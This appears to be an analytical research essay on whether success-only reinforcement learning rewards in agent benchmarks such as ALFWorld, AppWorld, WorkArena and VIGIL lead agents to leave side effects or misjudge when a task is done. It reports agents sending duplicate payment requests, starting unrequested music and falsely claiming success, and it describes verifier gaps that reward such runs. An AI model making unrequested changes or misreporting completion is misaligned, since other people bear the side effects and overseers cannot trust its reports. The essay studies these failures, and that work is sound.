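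| Microwave left running | No, heating is a single command | Separate on and off commands, and a clause about them |

Training can reinforce only behavior that appears in rollouts. In ALFWorld, an agent may shut the fridge in some rollouts and not in others, so an update can favor one behavior over the other. But no rollout includes the choice to leave a microwave running or switch it off. If an agent trained on ALFWorld later leaves a real microwave running, that behavior must come from the base model or from generalization, because training never reinforced it directly.

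### Indifference and pressure

If the reward has no term for the fridge, training may treat attempts that close it and attempts that leave it open exactly alike. Or it may make one of the two behaviors more likely, even though both earn the same reward. The outcome depends on how the algorithm divides credit among actions.

Suppose the agent attempts an egg game eight times, and each time it opens the fridge and takes out an egg. In four attempts, it then goes straight to the microwave and needs five more commands, the same five that end the printed game. In the other four, it closes the fridge first, so it needs six. All eight attempts succeed without an invalid action.

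GRPO compares only the total reward of each attempt. Every attempt receives 10, so the mean is 10 and every advantage is zero. Training therefore has no effect on whether the agent shuts the fridge.

GiGPO also compares the commands that the eight attempts chose when the agent stood at the open fridge with the egg in hand. With a discount of 0.95 per step, going to the microwave has a return of $10 \times 0.95^4 \approx 8.15$, and closing the fridge has a return of $10 \times 0.95^5 \approx 7.74$. Each return is about 0.2 from the mean of 7.94. The standard deviation is also about 0.2, so dividing by it gives −1 for closing the fridge and +1 for going to the microwave. The episode-level advantage is zero for all eight attempts and doesn't offset this difference, so GiGPO makes closing the fridge less likely.

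This result is derived from Feng and colleagues' published formulas and settings, not from measurements of an agent. It assumes that the program treats the eight situations as the same state, that closing the fridge takes exactly one command and saves none later, and that the attempts are otherwise equally long. It also leaves out the penalty for drifting from the base model, which would counteract the change if the base model tends to close fridges.

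If the program divides by the standard deviation, even a weak discount produces the same normalized values as in the example. A weaker discount shrinks both the difference in returns and the standard deviation, so the values remain −1 and +1. In the version of GiGPO that skips this division, the example's values are ±0.2, and a weaker discount does reduce the pressure.

The pressure also depends on how often the agent closes the fridge. If only one of the eight successful attempts does so, its normalized value at that step is −2.65, the same value that GRPO gives to a single failure among seven successes. If all eight attempts close the fridge, or none do, the pressure disappears because there is nothing to compare. GiGPO could train away an occasional habit of closing doors, but an agent that always closes them would face no pressure until it skipped one.

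Failed attempts change the picture considerably. Suppose that three attempts close the fridge and succeed, three leave it open and succeed, and two wander off to the stove and never heat the egg. The combined advantages are then:

| Next command | When all eight succeed | When two of the eight fail |
|---|---|---|
| Close the fridge | −1.00 | +1.09 |
| Go to the microwave | +1.00 | +1.21 |
| Wander off and fail | – | −3.46 |

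When a group of attempts includes both successes and failures, training reinforces closing the fridge in a successful attempt almost as much as leaving it open, because one extra step affects the reward much less than success or failure does. The pressure against closing the fridge therefore matters most late in training, when the agent wins nearly every game and its attempts differ mainly in speed.

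Because GiGPO discounts later wins, it discourages side effects that take extra commands to cause, such as heating a potato as well as the egg, or picking up a mug and dropping it in the sink. But it encourages side effects that take extra commands to avoid, such as leaving a door open.

The printed egg game helps show how far to trust such derivations. If heating works with the microwave closed, as Deshpande describes, the trained agent wasted a command by opening it at step 7. The discount should have discouraged this, just as it discourages closing the fridge. It may not have because nearly all attempts opened the microwave, so the groups rarely contained a shorter route for comparison.

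#### The step limit

The limit on steps per episode can also discourage an agent from closing doors, even without a discount. The kitchen in the printed egg game has nine cabinets and thirteen drawers. Searching a closed one takes two commands, to go there and open it, and closing it again takes a third. Once the agent has found the egg, it needs at least five more commands: take it, go to the microwave, heat it, go to a countertop and put it down.

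If the rest of the task takes 5 steps, a 50-step limit leaves 45 for the search. An agent that leaves everything open can search 22 closed receptacles, and an agent that closes each one can search 15. If the egg is in the twentieth, the agent that closes them runs out of steps and fails. If another attempt at the same game succeeded, GRPO then gives every command in the failed rollout a negative advantage, including the commands that closed doors. With the 30 steps that Fei and colleagues allowed, the two agents could search only 12 and 8 receptacles.

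This effect is also calculated rather than observed. It is probably minor in most games, since a competent agent looks in likely places first. The printed game ended after ten commands, which left plenty of commands to shut two doors.

### Pushing instead of grasping

Robots give a clearer example of how reinforcement learning can change a policy's method when the reward covers only the goal. In *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), Li, Zuo and colleagues trained models that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions, rewarding each rollout with 1 for success and 0 for failure. One simulated task was to move a can next to a pot. In the demonstrations the model first learned from, the robot grasped the can, lifted it and set it down at the target. After reinforcement learning, the model also moved the can by pushing it across the table, which no demonstration had shown.

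Li and colleagues call this a "pushcut" and reasonably present it as a strength, since the model found a workable method that nobody had taught it. The can ends up where it should be, and pushing is not in itself a side effect. On a crowded table, though, pushing the can may knock over other objects, and a reward based only on the can's final position would not change. The example shows that success-only training can replace a method learned by imitation, but it is not evidence that the new method does any damage.

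### Unrequested changes in AppWorld and WorkArena

ALFWorld's designers did not try to check for side effects. Abrich looked at two benchmarks whose designers did try, at least in part. In AppWorld, an agent operates simulated everyday apps, for instance to send payment requests or queue songs. In WorkArena, it uses a web browser to fill in forms and order items in ServiceNow, which is business software. Researchers use both benchmarks' verifiers to compute rewards for reinforcement learning.

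The audit is based on mutation testing, a technique in which software engineers plant faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. Abrich edited each benchmark's own correct solution by hand. Some edits left out part of the work or changed a requested value, and others added something unrequested. Each edited solution ran from a fresh start, a separate program checked which changes had taken place, and the benchmark's verifier graded the result. The separate check was needed because some edits are harmless. For example, liking a song twice may leave the same record as liking it once.

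One AppWorld task asks the agent to send a payment request to each coworker who hasn't paid for their share of a work dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. Abrich's edited version sent the last one twice, so one coworker received a duplicate request and an extra notification. The verifier passed it. AppWorld's tests include frame conditions that check which database tables changed and whether any existing requests were altered or missing. But the tests match new requests to the expected ones by recipient, so they treat two requests to the same person as one, and no test checks how many requests were sent.

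Repeating the last write (the last command that changes stored data) produced 39 passes across 48 AppWorld tasks. In 33 of these, the repetition added no further writes, so Abrich did not count them as errors. The other 6 were confirmed duplicates, three in versions of the dinner task and three in versions of a task of adding songs to a queue. AppWorld's tests rejected duplicates in three other groups of tasks, so the gap comes from particular tests rather than the benchmark's overall design.

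Abrich added one check to the tests for each task, requiring exactly one new request per coworker in one task and exactly the right number of new songs in the other. The repaired tests rejected all 6 duplicates and passed all 6 correct solutions. They also passed all 13 earlier runs by language-model agents that the original tests had accepted. In one of those runs, the agent had started playing music that nobody had asked for. The repaired test still accepted that run because the added check only counts new songs.

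WorkArena has a check for agents that change form fields outside the task. A script in the web page sets a flag when this happens, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When the verifier ran once after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. Abrich had scheduled 84 such comparisons, but technical problems left the other 48 unresolved.

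BrowserGym, the framework that runs WorkArena, normally calls the verifier after each of the agent's steps, which helps if the agent submits the form in a separate step. Abrich tested this arrangement with 12 extra fields. The verifier caught all 12 when the agent filled the extra field first. When the agent filled it last, the verifier caught all 4 drop-down menus but none of the 8 text and reference fields (a reference field links to another record). The likely cause is that a drop-down menu signals a change to the browser as soon as the user picks an option, while a text field does so only when the user moves on to something else. If the agent submits the form next, the flag is set just before the page disappears. A repaired verifier that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

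Both verifiers did well at detecting missing or incorrect work. Abrich graded 261 runs with such errors, and the verifiers rejected 252. In the other 9, the edit left out a field that already defaulted to the requested value, so the result was still correct. Every confirmed false pass in the audit involved an unrequested change.

That contrast is striking but partly a result of the method, because Abrich read the verifiers' source code before writing the edits and could target weak spots. The counts therefore don't estimate how often verifiers miss side effects. Abrich also has a commercial interest in the problem, as head of a company that develops tools for checking the effects of automated actions. But Abrich cites a similar pattern in a 2026 study by Sun, who altered the final states of tasks in three benchmarks. The verifiers rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations, and the ten they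 missed were all collateral changes.

Three reinforcement learning methods, CANOPY, Entropy-Preserving RL and ProCredit, train on a set of 90 AppWorld tasks that includes the dinner task. They compute rewards from the test results, so a solution that sends the duplicate request earns the same maximum reward as the correct one. Abrich concludes that training on such a reward would neither correct an agent that sends duplicates nor push an agent toward sending them, which is a more cautious claim than the word "loophole" suggests. As in the GRPO example with the fridge, the reward is the same with or without the side effect, but here the side effect reaches another person.

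Abrich adds that a method could still divide the same reward differently among an agent's steps. A discount like GiGPO's would discourage a duplicate payment request if sending it took an extra step and so delayed the end of the run. But it would also discourage extra work that prevents a side effect, such as shutting a fridge.

Agents sometimes repeat payment requests even when no one has deliberately introduced the error. In AppWorld's published test runs from 2024, an agent created a payment request in 249 runs and made the same call twice in 29 of those. At least 6 of the 29 ended with two identical requests in the database. All 29 failed and so earned no credit, in some cases because the tests counted the requests. None of them came from the two tasks with the gap in their tests.

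Abrich trained no agent, so it is unknown whether reinforcement learning on these verifiers makes duplicates or stray form entries more common. To test this, Abrich proposes training one agent with the original AppWorld tests and another with the repaired ones, using the same amount of computation for each, and counting duplicate writes as training proceeds.

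## Who decides when to stop

In ALFWorld, the game ends as soon as the agent reaches its goal. If the goal is to put an egg on the countertop, an agent that left the fridge open while looking for the egg can't go back to shut it afterward. Because every successful attempt ends at the goal, training can seem to teach the agent to stop there.

That claim conflates four things. The goal predicate becomes true when a hot egg is on a countertop, whether or not the agent notices. The environment ends the episode when its program stops taking commands. Self-termination is the agent's decision to declare the task finished. Post-goal behavior is what the agent does after the goal predicate becomes true, if it can still act.

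*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that turns on a lamp, as its task requires, and then keeps moving around because it hasn't recognized that the task is complete. During this post-goal behavior, the goal predicate is true, but the episode is still running and the agent hasn't declared the task done.

An environment can also end an episode without success. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains the usual terms. Termination means the state has met some condition, such as the goal, and truncation means the time limit has run out.

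### No way to stop, and nothing after the goal

The training program in ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.common.workflows.envs.alfworld.alfworld_workflow* gives the model a prompt listing thirteen ALFWorld commands, from "look" to "slice", none of which means "finished". The program then gets up to 30 commands from the model, one at a time, and sends each to the game. When the game returns "done", the program records the reward and stops. If all 30 commands are used without success, the reward is −0.1.

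Other setups work the same way. The standard training prompt, reproduced in *State2State* (2026), tells the agent to choose an admissible action at every step. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) uses a prompt that doesn't list the admissible actions, but the eleven kinds of command it describes don't include a finish command either. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) tell their agent to "Continue until the environment reports success or the turn budget ends."

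A training program could not collect more steps after a game ends just by sending more commands. ALFWorld runs on the TextWorld engine. According to that engine's documentation, *Envs*, commands have no effect once a game is done, unless the program has turned on automatic resetting. In that case, the next command restarts the game.

Fei and colleagues' Embodied Planner-R1 is an exception to the first half of this pattern because its agent has a "done" action. But if the game still ends automatically when the agent reaches the goal, the agent can use "done" only before then, which guarantees failure in an episode that might have succeeded. A reward based only on completion would then teach the agent not to use "done".

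### What the training formula covers

Leaving out the clipping and the drift penalty, a training update moves the model's weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right], \qquad T = \min(t_g, H).$$

Here $h_t$ is what the agent sees before it gives command $a_t$, $A_t$ is the advantage of that command, $t_g$ is the number of the command that makes the goal true, and $H$ is the step limit. Each term in the sum raises or lowers the probability of one command in one situation. The sum ends at $t_g$ at the latest, so it has no terms for situations where the goal already holds.

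Three agents could play the printed egg game identically through the tenth command, where it ended, but differ in what they would do if they could continue. One would do nothing, another would go back and close the microwave and the fridge, and the third would pick the egg up again and drop it in the sink. All three produce the same ten-command rollout, so they get the same reward and the same advantages. The formula therefore doesn't directly reward or penalize stopping or carrying on, so it does not support the claim that the agent learns to stop at the goal.

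The drift penalty does not directly keep the agent's behavior after reaching the goal close to the base model's, because training programs usually estimate the penalty on the same rollouts.

Post-goal behavior can still change during training, because the model uses the same weights in every situation, but the formula doesn't determine how. During training, the program asks the agent for a command only while the task is unfinished, so the agent never loses reward by assuming there is more to do. In the game with two remote controls, for instance, the player puts down the first, gets the usual confirmation, and should go looking for the second. In a home that doesn't announce success, the agent would also get an ordinary confirmation after its last step, and it might keep looking for work. But it might instead stop, because a language model can read that the hot egg is on the countertop and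 conclude that nothing remains to be done.

Demonstrations can include the time after the goal is reached if someone records or adds it. *π_RL* (2025), a study of robot-control models, prepared 16,384 pick-and-place demonstrations for imitation training. It appended 15 extra frames to each one to reinforce the idea that the motion was complete, whereas an ALFWorld rollout contains no such frames.

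### Tidying before the last command

Training can still teach the agent to reach the goal sooner, because of the step limit and because discounting favors short rollouts. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an average of 14.7 steps per ALFWorld game for an agent trained with GiGPO and 12.5 for one trained with the newer method it proposes. With the usual limit of 50 steps, such agents have about 35 commands left, but the game ends before they can use them for anything else, such as closing doors.

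The agent earns credit for tidying only if it tidies before the command that completes the task. A person would more likely cook the egg, put it down, and then tidy the kitchen. Some of the tidying is easy to do earlier. The agent in the printed game opened the microwave while holding the egg, so it could presumably have closed the door while holding it too.

Other work is more awkward because the agent can carry only one object at a time. If it has taken a mug to the sink by mistake and is now holding the hot egg, it must put down the egg before it can return the mug, but setting the egd on a countertop would end the game. It would have to leave the egg somewhere else, such as on a stove burner, return the mug, and then fetch the egg again.

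In some games, the player cannot tidy up before meeting the goal. The alarm-clock game ended with the clock still in the player's hand, so the player could only have returned it to the desk afterwards. Examine in Light tasks like this one make up about 9% of the training games. The same may be true of putting a clean knife in a drawer. If the drawer has to be open to receive the knife, as in a real kitchen, the player meets the goal while the drawer is open, and every successful rollout ends that way. Deducting points for open drawers would then penalize all successes equally, unless the episode continued past the goal.

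### Environments that make the agent commit

The text game ALFWorld removed the stopping decision that agents make in *ALFRED*, the visual benchmark it is based on. An ALFRED agent has thirteen actions: five for moving and looking, seven for handling objects, and a Stop action that ends the episode. The first ALFRED agents learned when to use Stop by imitating expert demonstrations.

In WebShop, reinforcement learning can train such a decision directly. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, made the purchase the end of the episode. The agent's click on "Buy" triggers the grading, which uses this formula:

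$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{matching attributes} + \text{matching options} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{requested attributes} + \text{requested options} + 1}$$

The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the grade for the wrong type of product, and the price counts as 1 or 0. One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers with puffy soles that are good in the rain, for less than $90. It specifies two attributes (waterproof and soft sole), one option (the color) and a price. An agent that buys the right shoe without selecting the color gets 3/4, whereas the usual all-or-nothing reward would give it 0.

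Suppose an agent finds this shoe in each of eight attempts. In three it selects the right color and buys the shoe, in two it buys the shoe without selecting the color, and in three it browses until it runs out of turns (Jung and colleagues allow 15). The mean reward is 3/8. Jung and colleagues subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so each correct purchase gets an advantage of +0.625 and each of the other attempts gets −0.375. Because the click on "Buy" is a command in the rollout like any other, training makes it more likely when the right color is selected and less likely when it isn't. Training also makes the agent less likely to keep browsing until its turns run out.

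Committing too soon can lead to purchases that only partly match the instruction. Yao and colleagues tested a fixed script that searches for the exact words of the instruction and buys the first result without choosing any options. Its average grade was 45.6 out of 100, but only 9.6% of its purchases were fully correct.

SearchQA, which Jung and colleagues also use, poses a similar problem with questions instead of products. The agent can search a collection of Wikipedia text for up to 30 turns and ends the episode by submitting an answer. The training reward is 1 if the answer matches the expected one and 0 otherwise, so the agent has to judge when it has enough information to answer.

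Neither environment trains what an agent does after reaching the goal, since both end the episode when the agent commits. They also can't be used to test whether an agent recognizes that it has already succeeded. A WebShop agent hasn't completed its task until it buys something, so committing is part of the goal. In a household task, the goal can be met for a while before anyone declares success.

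### VIGIL: reaching the goal and reporting it

Chen, Fang and colleagues built VIGIL, published in May 2026, to measure those two things separately. It has 1,000 fixed episodes in simulated houses. At each step the agent gets one camera image from its own viewpoint and a text record of up to 20 earlier turns. It can move, look up or down, act on whatever is at a chosen point in the image, or submit a report.

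An agent can end an episode only by submitting a report, which contains a status, such as "success", "fail" or "open", and a short justification. Without a report, the episode ends when the agent uses up its steps (5 to 40, depending on the task) or makes too many invalid actions. The environment never confirms that an action worked or that the task is complete, because an agent could then write a correct report just by repeating the confirmation.

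Each of the eight kinds of task has 125 episodes. In the four simple kinds, the agent clicks on a named object, moves close to one, finds one that is out of view, or says whether something is open or closed, or on or off. In the other four, it handles objects, for instance by opening a fridge, and sometimes must first search for the object or clear an obstacle.

Each episode gets two scores:

$$W = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the goal holds in the final state}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad B = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } W = 1 \text{ and the agent ends with a matching report}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

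If the task is to open the fridge, an agent that opens it and reports success gets $W = 1$ and $B = 1$. An agent that opens it but then wanders around until its steps run out gets $W = 1$ and $B = 0$, which Chen, Fang and colleagues call post-attainment drift. An agent that reports success with the fridge still shut gets $W = 0$ and $B = 0$.

$W$ depends on the final state, so an agent that reaches the goal and then undoes it generally gets no credit. Robot researchers sometimes use a looser rule. *SOLE-R1* (2026) counts a test episode as successful if the goal holds at any step, so a robot that lifts an object and immediately drops it can pass.

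Chen, Fang and colleagues compared 20 models and analyzed ten of them in detail:

| Model | Goal held at the end (of 1,000) | No report in those episodes | Success with correct report ($B$) | False claims of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 577 | 4 (0.7%) | 56.4% | 225 |
| GPT-5.4 | 292 | 4 (1.4%) | 24.7% | 302 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 404 | 17 (4.2%) | 37.1% | 353 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 252 | 15 (6.0%) | 21.1% | 650 |
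| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking version | 307 | 21 (6.8%) | 26.4% | 260 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 420 | 45 (10.7%) | 36.2% | 219 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 467 | 72 (15.4%) | 37.8% | 165 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 295 | 56 (19.0%) | 21.3% | 198 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 392 | 166 (42.3%) | 18.9% | 153 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 201 (50.4%) | 17.4% | 49 |

InternVL3.5-38B and Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal about equally often, so a test like ALFWorld's would have given them about the same score. But InternVL never reported in about half of those episodes, and its score when a report is required is less than half of Doubao's. After reaching the goal, InternVL mostly kept issuing navigation commands, while Gemini-3.1-Pro most often reported.

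When a model did report correctly, it did so on average 0.9 to 1.9 steps after the goal first became true, so slowness doesn't explain the missing reports. Getting stuck explains little of the problem for InternVL. Chen, Fang and colleagues repeated the test with two added signals, one for a blocked path and one for an object out of reach. InternVL's blocked moves fell from 11.9 to 7.4 per episode, but the share of all its episodes that ended without a report stayed at about two thirds. With the same signals, Qwen3.6-27B's share fell by 17.6 percentage points.

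An agent can report nearly all of its successes and still judge poorly when a task is done. Claude-Sonnet-4 rarely failed to report a success, but it also falsely claimed success in 650 episodes, and in 88% of those it had made no progress on the task. Newer models still make this kind of error. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested current models, including Astra and Opus 5.5, on 84 simulated robot tasks and found that agents sometimes stopped correcting an unfinished task because they believed the goal was already met.

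VIGIL is weaker evidence about household chores than its setting suggests. Judging by the scores for each kind of task, 342 of InternVL's 399 completed episodes came from the four simple kinds, in which the agent doesn't have to change anything in the house. In one of these, it clicked on the right object in 99 of 125 episodes but followed up with a correct report in only 20. The pattern is similar in the simplest handling task, such as opening a fridge already in view, but the numbers are small. InternVL reached the goal 39 times and reported correctly 9 times.

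Chen, Fang and colleagues do not say whether any of these models were trained on household success rewards. Some, such as MiMo-Embodied-7B, are specialized for robotics, but the study compares finished models without varying their training, so we can't attribute the missing reports to rewards like ALFWorld's. The missing reports do show that reaching a goal and recognizing it are separate abilities, so a high ALFWorld score is little evidence that an agent would recognize when it was done. VIGIL also doesn't score side effects, so its results don't show what condition the wandering left the house in.

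### Giving ALFWorld agents an exit

A year earlier, in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) had given ALFWorld agents a way to stop, for a different reason. An agent that can't solve a task often repeats useless commands until it reaches the step limit, which wastes computation. They tried two methods on four open models, without further training. The intrinsic method adds an instruction to the prompt that allows the agent to exit. In the extrinsic method, after every step, the same model answers a separate yes-or-no question about whether to end the attempt. They also combined the two, requiring the agent to confirm any exit the separate check proposed.

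They counted wasted steps as those after the last one that achieved a new subgoal. A successful attempt has none by definition. Each cell below gives the success rate on the 134 ALFWorld tasks, followed by the average number of wasted steps:

| Model | No exit | Exit instruction | Separate check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1% / 13.8 | 14.2% / 4.1 | 20.9% / 2.5 | 21.6% / 4.5 |
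| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1% / 2.3 | 61.2% / 1.4 | 70.2% / 1.4 | 80.6% / 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.9% / 13.9 | 14.9% / 5.9 | 11.2% / 8.9 | 17.2% / 12.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 58.2% / 5.0 | 31.3% / 4.0 | 57.5% / 4.5 | 57.5% / 5.7 |

Lu and colleagues describe the loss of success as minor, which fits only some of these results. With the exit instruction, Mistral 24B wasted only one fewer step per game, and its success rate fell by almost half. The separate check worked much better for Llama 3.1 8B, cutting wasted steps by more than 80% while lowering the success rate by about two percentage points.

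These figures measure how well a model judges when to give up. The study counts successful attempts as having no waste, so it doesn't show whether an agent can tell that it has finished. Quitting before reaching the goal saves effort if the game is hopeless but otherwise loses a success.

Training on success alone would give an agent little reason to learn when to give up. A failed attempt earns 0 whether it lasts 10 commands or 40, and discounting 0 still gives 0. Feng and colleagues' deduction for invalid actions would slightly favor giving up, but only for an agent that would otherwise keep taking invalid actions.

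## When neglect counts as a learned disposition

A learned disposition is a tendency that training produced and that appears across situations, including some unlike the training tasks. If a trained agent heats an egg and leaves the fridge open, that one case doesn't establish that training produced the tendency or that it appears elsewhere. The base model might have left the fridge open too, before any reinforcement learning.

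*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) describes propensities as systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviors and distinguishes them from capabilities. An agent that leaves a fridge open because it can't work out how to close it lacks a capability, but if it closes the fridge when asked and otherwise leaves it open, it has a tendency. Neglect here means leaving a side effect that the agent could have avoided or undone.

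Let $q_M(c)$ be the share of opportunities in which model $M$ neglects a side effect in situation $c$. A learned disposition to neglect requires

$$q_{\text{trained}}(c) > q_{\text{base}}(c)$$

for a wide range of situations $c$, and not only for the training games. Two weaker things are easy to confuse with it.

One is a habit the base model already had, where both numbers are high and about equal. Such habits are common. For example, *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) tested agents that must gather evidence before they commit to an answer. The base models already committed too early before any reinforcement learning, even though their prompts told them to wait until the evidence settled the matter. Anyone who tested only the trained versions could easily have blamed the training.

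The other is behavior that was never trained, such as what an ALFWorld agent does after reaching its goal. It comes from the base model or is a side effect of training other behavior.

The argument that success rewards teach neglect then needs four premises:

1. The reward credits clean and messy successes alike.
2. Training therefore preserves or increases messy behavior.
3. The change lies in the policy, and not only in the environment.
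4. The behavior persists when the tasks or the stakes change.

### Equal credit

Chen and Chen's fixed script is good evidence that tidying earns no reward. For each kind of object, the script ranks receptacles by how often they held that object in the training games. To clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, for example, it tries cabinets 6, 5 and 4, finds the bowl in cabinet 4, and then follows a fixed sequence of take, clean and place, finishing in ten steps. As Chen and Chen describe it, the script opens whatever is closed but has no step for closing anything. It still solves all 134 unseen games, in 9.7 steps on average, while the hand-written expert that comes with ALFWorld solves 90.3%.

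One can accept this and still object to the word "messy". The player's instruction is to put a hot egg on the countertop and doesn't mention the fridge. Someone cooking a meal may want the fridge left open for a minute. On this view, the agent did exactly what it was told but failed to meet a standard that somebody added afterwards.

I think this objection is right about the word, but the premise still holds because the reward is the same either way. The objection does mean that showing neglect requires stronger evidence, namely an agent that leaves the fridge open even when the user plainly wants it shut.

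### Whether equal credit changes the policy

The obvious reply to the second premise is that indifference gives no push, as in the GRPO example with the fridge.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show why this is too quick. They analyze a simplified learner that chooses among several outcomes and adjusts one number for each. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is how far its reward lies above the current average, then

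$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

Suppose the agent stands at the open fridge with the egg in its hand. It goes straight to the microwave 60% of the time, closes the fridge first 20% of the time, and wanders off and fails the remaining 20%. With a reward of 1 for success, the average is 0.8, so both successful choices have $a = 0.2$. The right-hand side is $0.6 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.08$. This is positive, so going straight to the microwave becomes more likely relative to closing the fridge first. Both choices earn the same reward, but the agent goes straight to the microwave more often, so that choice gets more of the credit.

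If we follow these equations until the agent wanders off only 1% of the time, the microwave's share of the successful choices rises from 75% to about 91%. This shift comes entirely from the failures, because if the agent never wandered off, both advantages would be zero and the proportions would not change. A test that rewards successful options equally therefore doesn't shift their proportions when every option at that step leads to success equally often, but it can while the agent is still learning to avoid a bad option. The same arithmetic would help preserve tidiness in a base model that usually closed the fridge.

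A language model doesn't have a separate number for each choice, so the 91% shouldn't be read as a forecast. The calculation also leaves out the drift penalty.

#### What the drift penalty protects

The penalty for moving away from the base model gives the second premise its hardest problem. Take a learner that maximizes its average reward $R$ minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the base policy $\pi_0$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\log \pi^* = \log \pi_0 + R/\beta + \text{constant}$, and for two behaviors this means

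$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{close})}{\pi^*(\text{leave})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{close})}{\pi_0(\text{leave})}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\text{close}} - R_{\text{leave}}}{\beta}\right).$$

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the base model's ratio stays the same. A base model that closes the fridge once for every three times it leaves it open should do the same after training. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that the size of $\beta$ makes no difference here. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't change how often the rarer of two equally rewarded behaviors occurs relative to the other.

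This supports the premise's claim that training preserves the habit but contradicts its claim that training increases it. A habit that training only preserves comes from the base model, so it isn't a learned disposition.

The penalty may not protect tidiness this well in practice. The formula describes the best possible policy, and a training run of 150 iterations may stop well short of it. The usual penalty is also weak. *PGPO* (2026) still uses Feng and colleagues' weight of 0.01, which may be too low to pull the policy back by much before training ends. Du and colleagues' curriculum has no penalty.

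The other reason is the exponential, which makes exact indifference fragile. With $\beta = 0.01$, a reward difference of 0.1, the deduction for one invalid action, multiplies the ratio by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. (Real training programs rescale the rewards, so this shows how sensitive the formula is but doesn't predict the effect in training.) A discount like GiGPO's, which slightly lowers the return if the agent uses an extra command to shut the fridge, could be enough to end the indifference.

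#### A measured case

All of this is theory, but Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured something close to it in a much simpler world in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games. In one example, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is more likely to work. They controlled how often players in the training games switched to the hammer, then compared each model after reinforcement learning with its base model on the same decisions.

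When the switch occurred in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Training reduced the small probability that the base model had assigned to the hammer by a quarter to a half. The runs kept earning rewards for using the key in other games and rarely had a chance to earn one for using the hammer.

So reinforcement learning can make a rare behavior rarer even when the behavior is useful. The comparison with ALFWorld is imperfect because these runs had no drift penalty and the models had about 10.7 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the smallest ALFWorld agents discussed here. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs did learn the switch. More training wouldn't restore a habit of closing the fridge in the same way, because closing it isn't useful in ALFWorld and never wins a game that leaving it open would lose.

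### The policy or the environment

Some mess results from the test setup and is not evidence of a learned disposition. *AgentRL* (2025) describes a game in which a trained model finds a saltshaker on a countertop, opens a drawer and puts the saltshaker inside, which completes the task. The paper reasonably presents this as a success. The drawer presumably stays open, but only because the game ends at that moment. The two-step history in the usual prompt can also make an agent look careless.

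Testing whether the policy has changed requires either keeping the environment fixed and swapping the models, or changing the environment and observing what the trained model does. LOOKOUT, the evaluation protocol that Chen and Chen published in November 2026, does both.

#### LOOKOUT

The protocol is meant to find out which parts of its input an agent uses. Chen and Chen ran two base models and four trained ones on all 274 test games, with these changes:

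- They emptied every observation in the prompt but kept the true list of admissible actions.
- They added decoys to the list, so that every receptacle seemed to offer the target object.
- They made 30% of the agent's accepted manipulations fail silently, leaving the room as it was.
- They told the agent where the object was, sometimes falsely.

They also prepared 6,494 prompts from fixed moments in the expert's games. In some, the agent had just taken, heated, cooled or cleaned something, and they replaced the game's confirmation with "Nothing happens." A sensible agent would try again. The last column below measures how much the probability of the right next action changed in response, where 0 means the agent ignored the new message and 1 means it followed the message completely. The other columns give the success rate on the unseen games, in percent.

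| Model | Normal | Observations blank | Decoy list | Blank and decoy | Silent failures | False hint | Response to "Nothing happens" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.07 |
| with PPO | 50.7 | 25.4 | 42.5 | 9.7 | 41.8 | 34.3 | 0.03 |
| with GRPO | 60.5 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 0.30 |
| with GiGPO | 79.1 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 | 67.2 | 61.9 | 0.08 |
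| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 18.7 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 3.0 | 0.01 |
| with GiGPO | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 64.9 | 0.03 |

The larger GiGPO agent still solves 74.6% of the games when every observation is blank, mostly because the action list contains the same information. It depends on having at least one of these sources, since its success rate falls to 23.9% when Chen and Chen spoil both.

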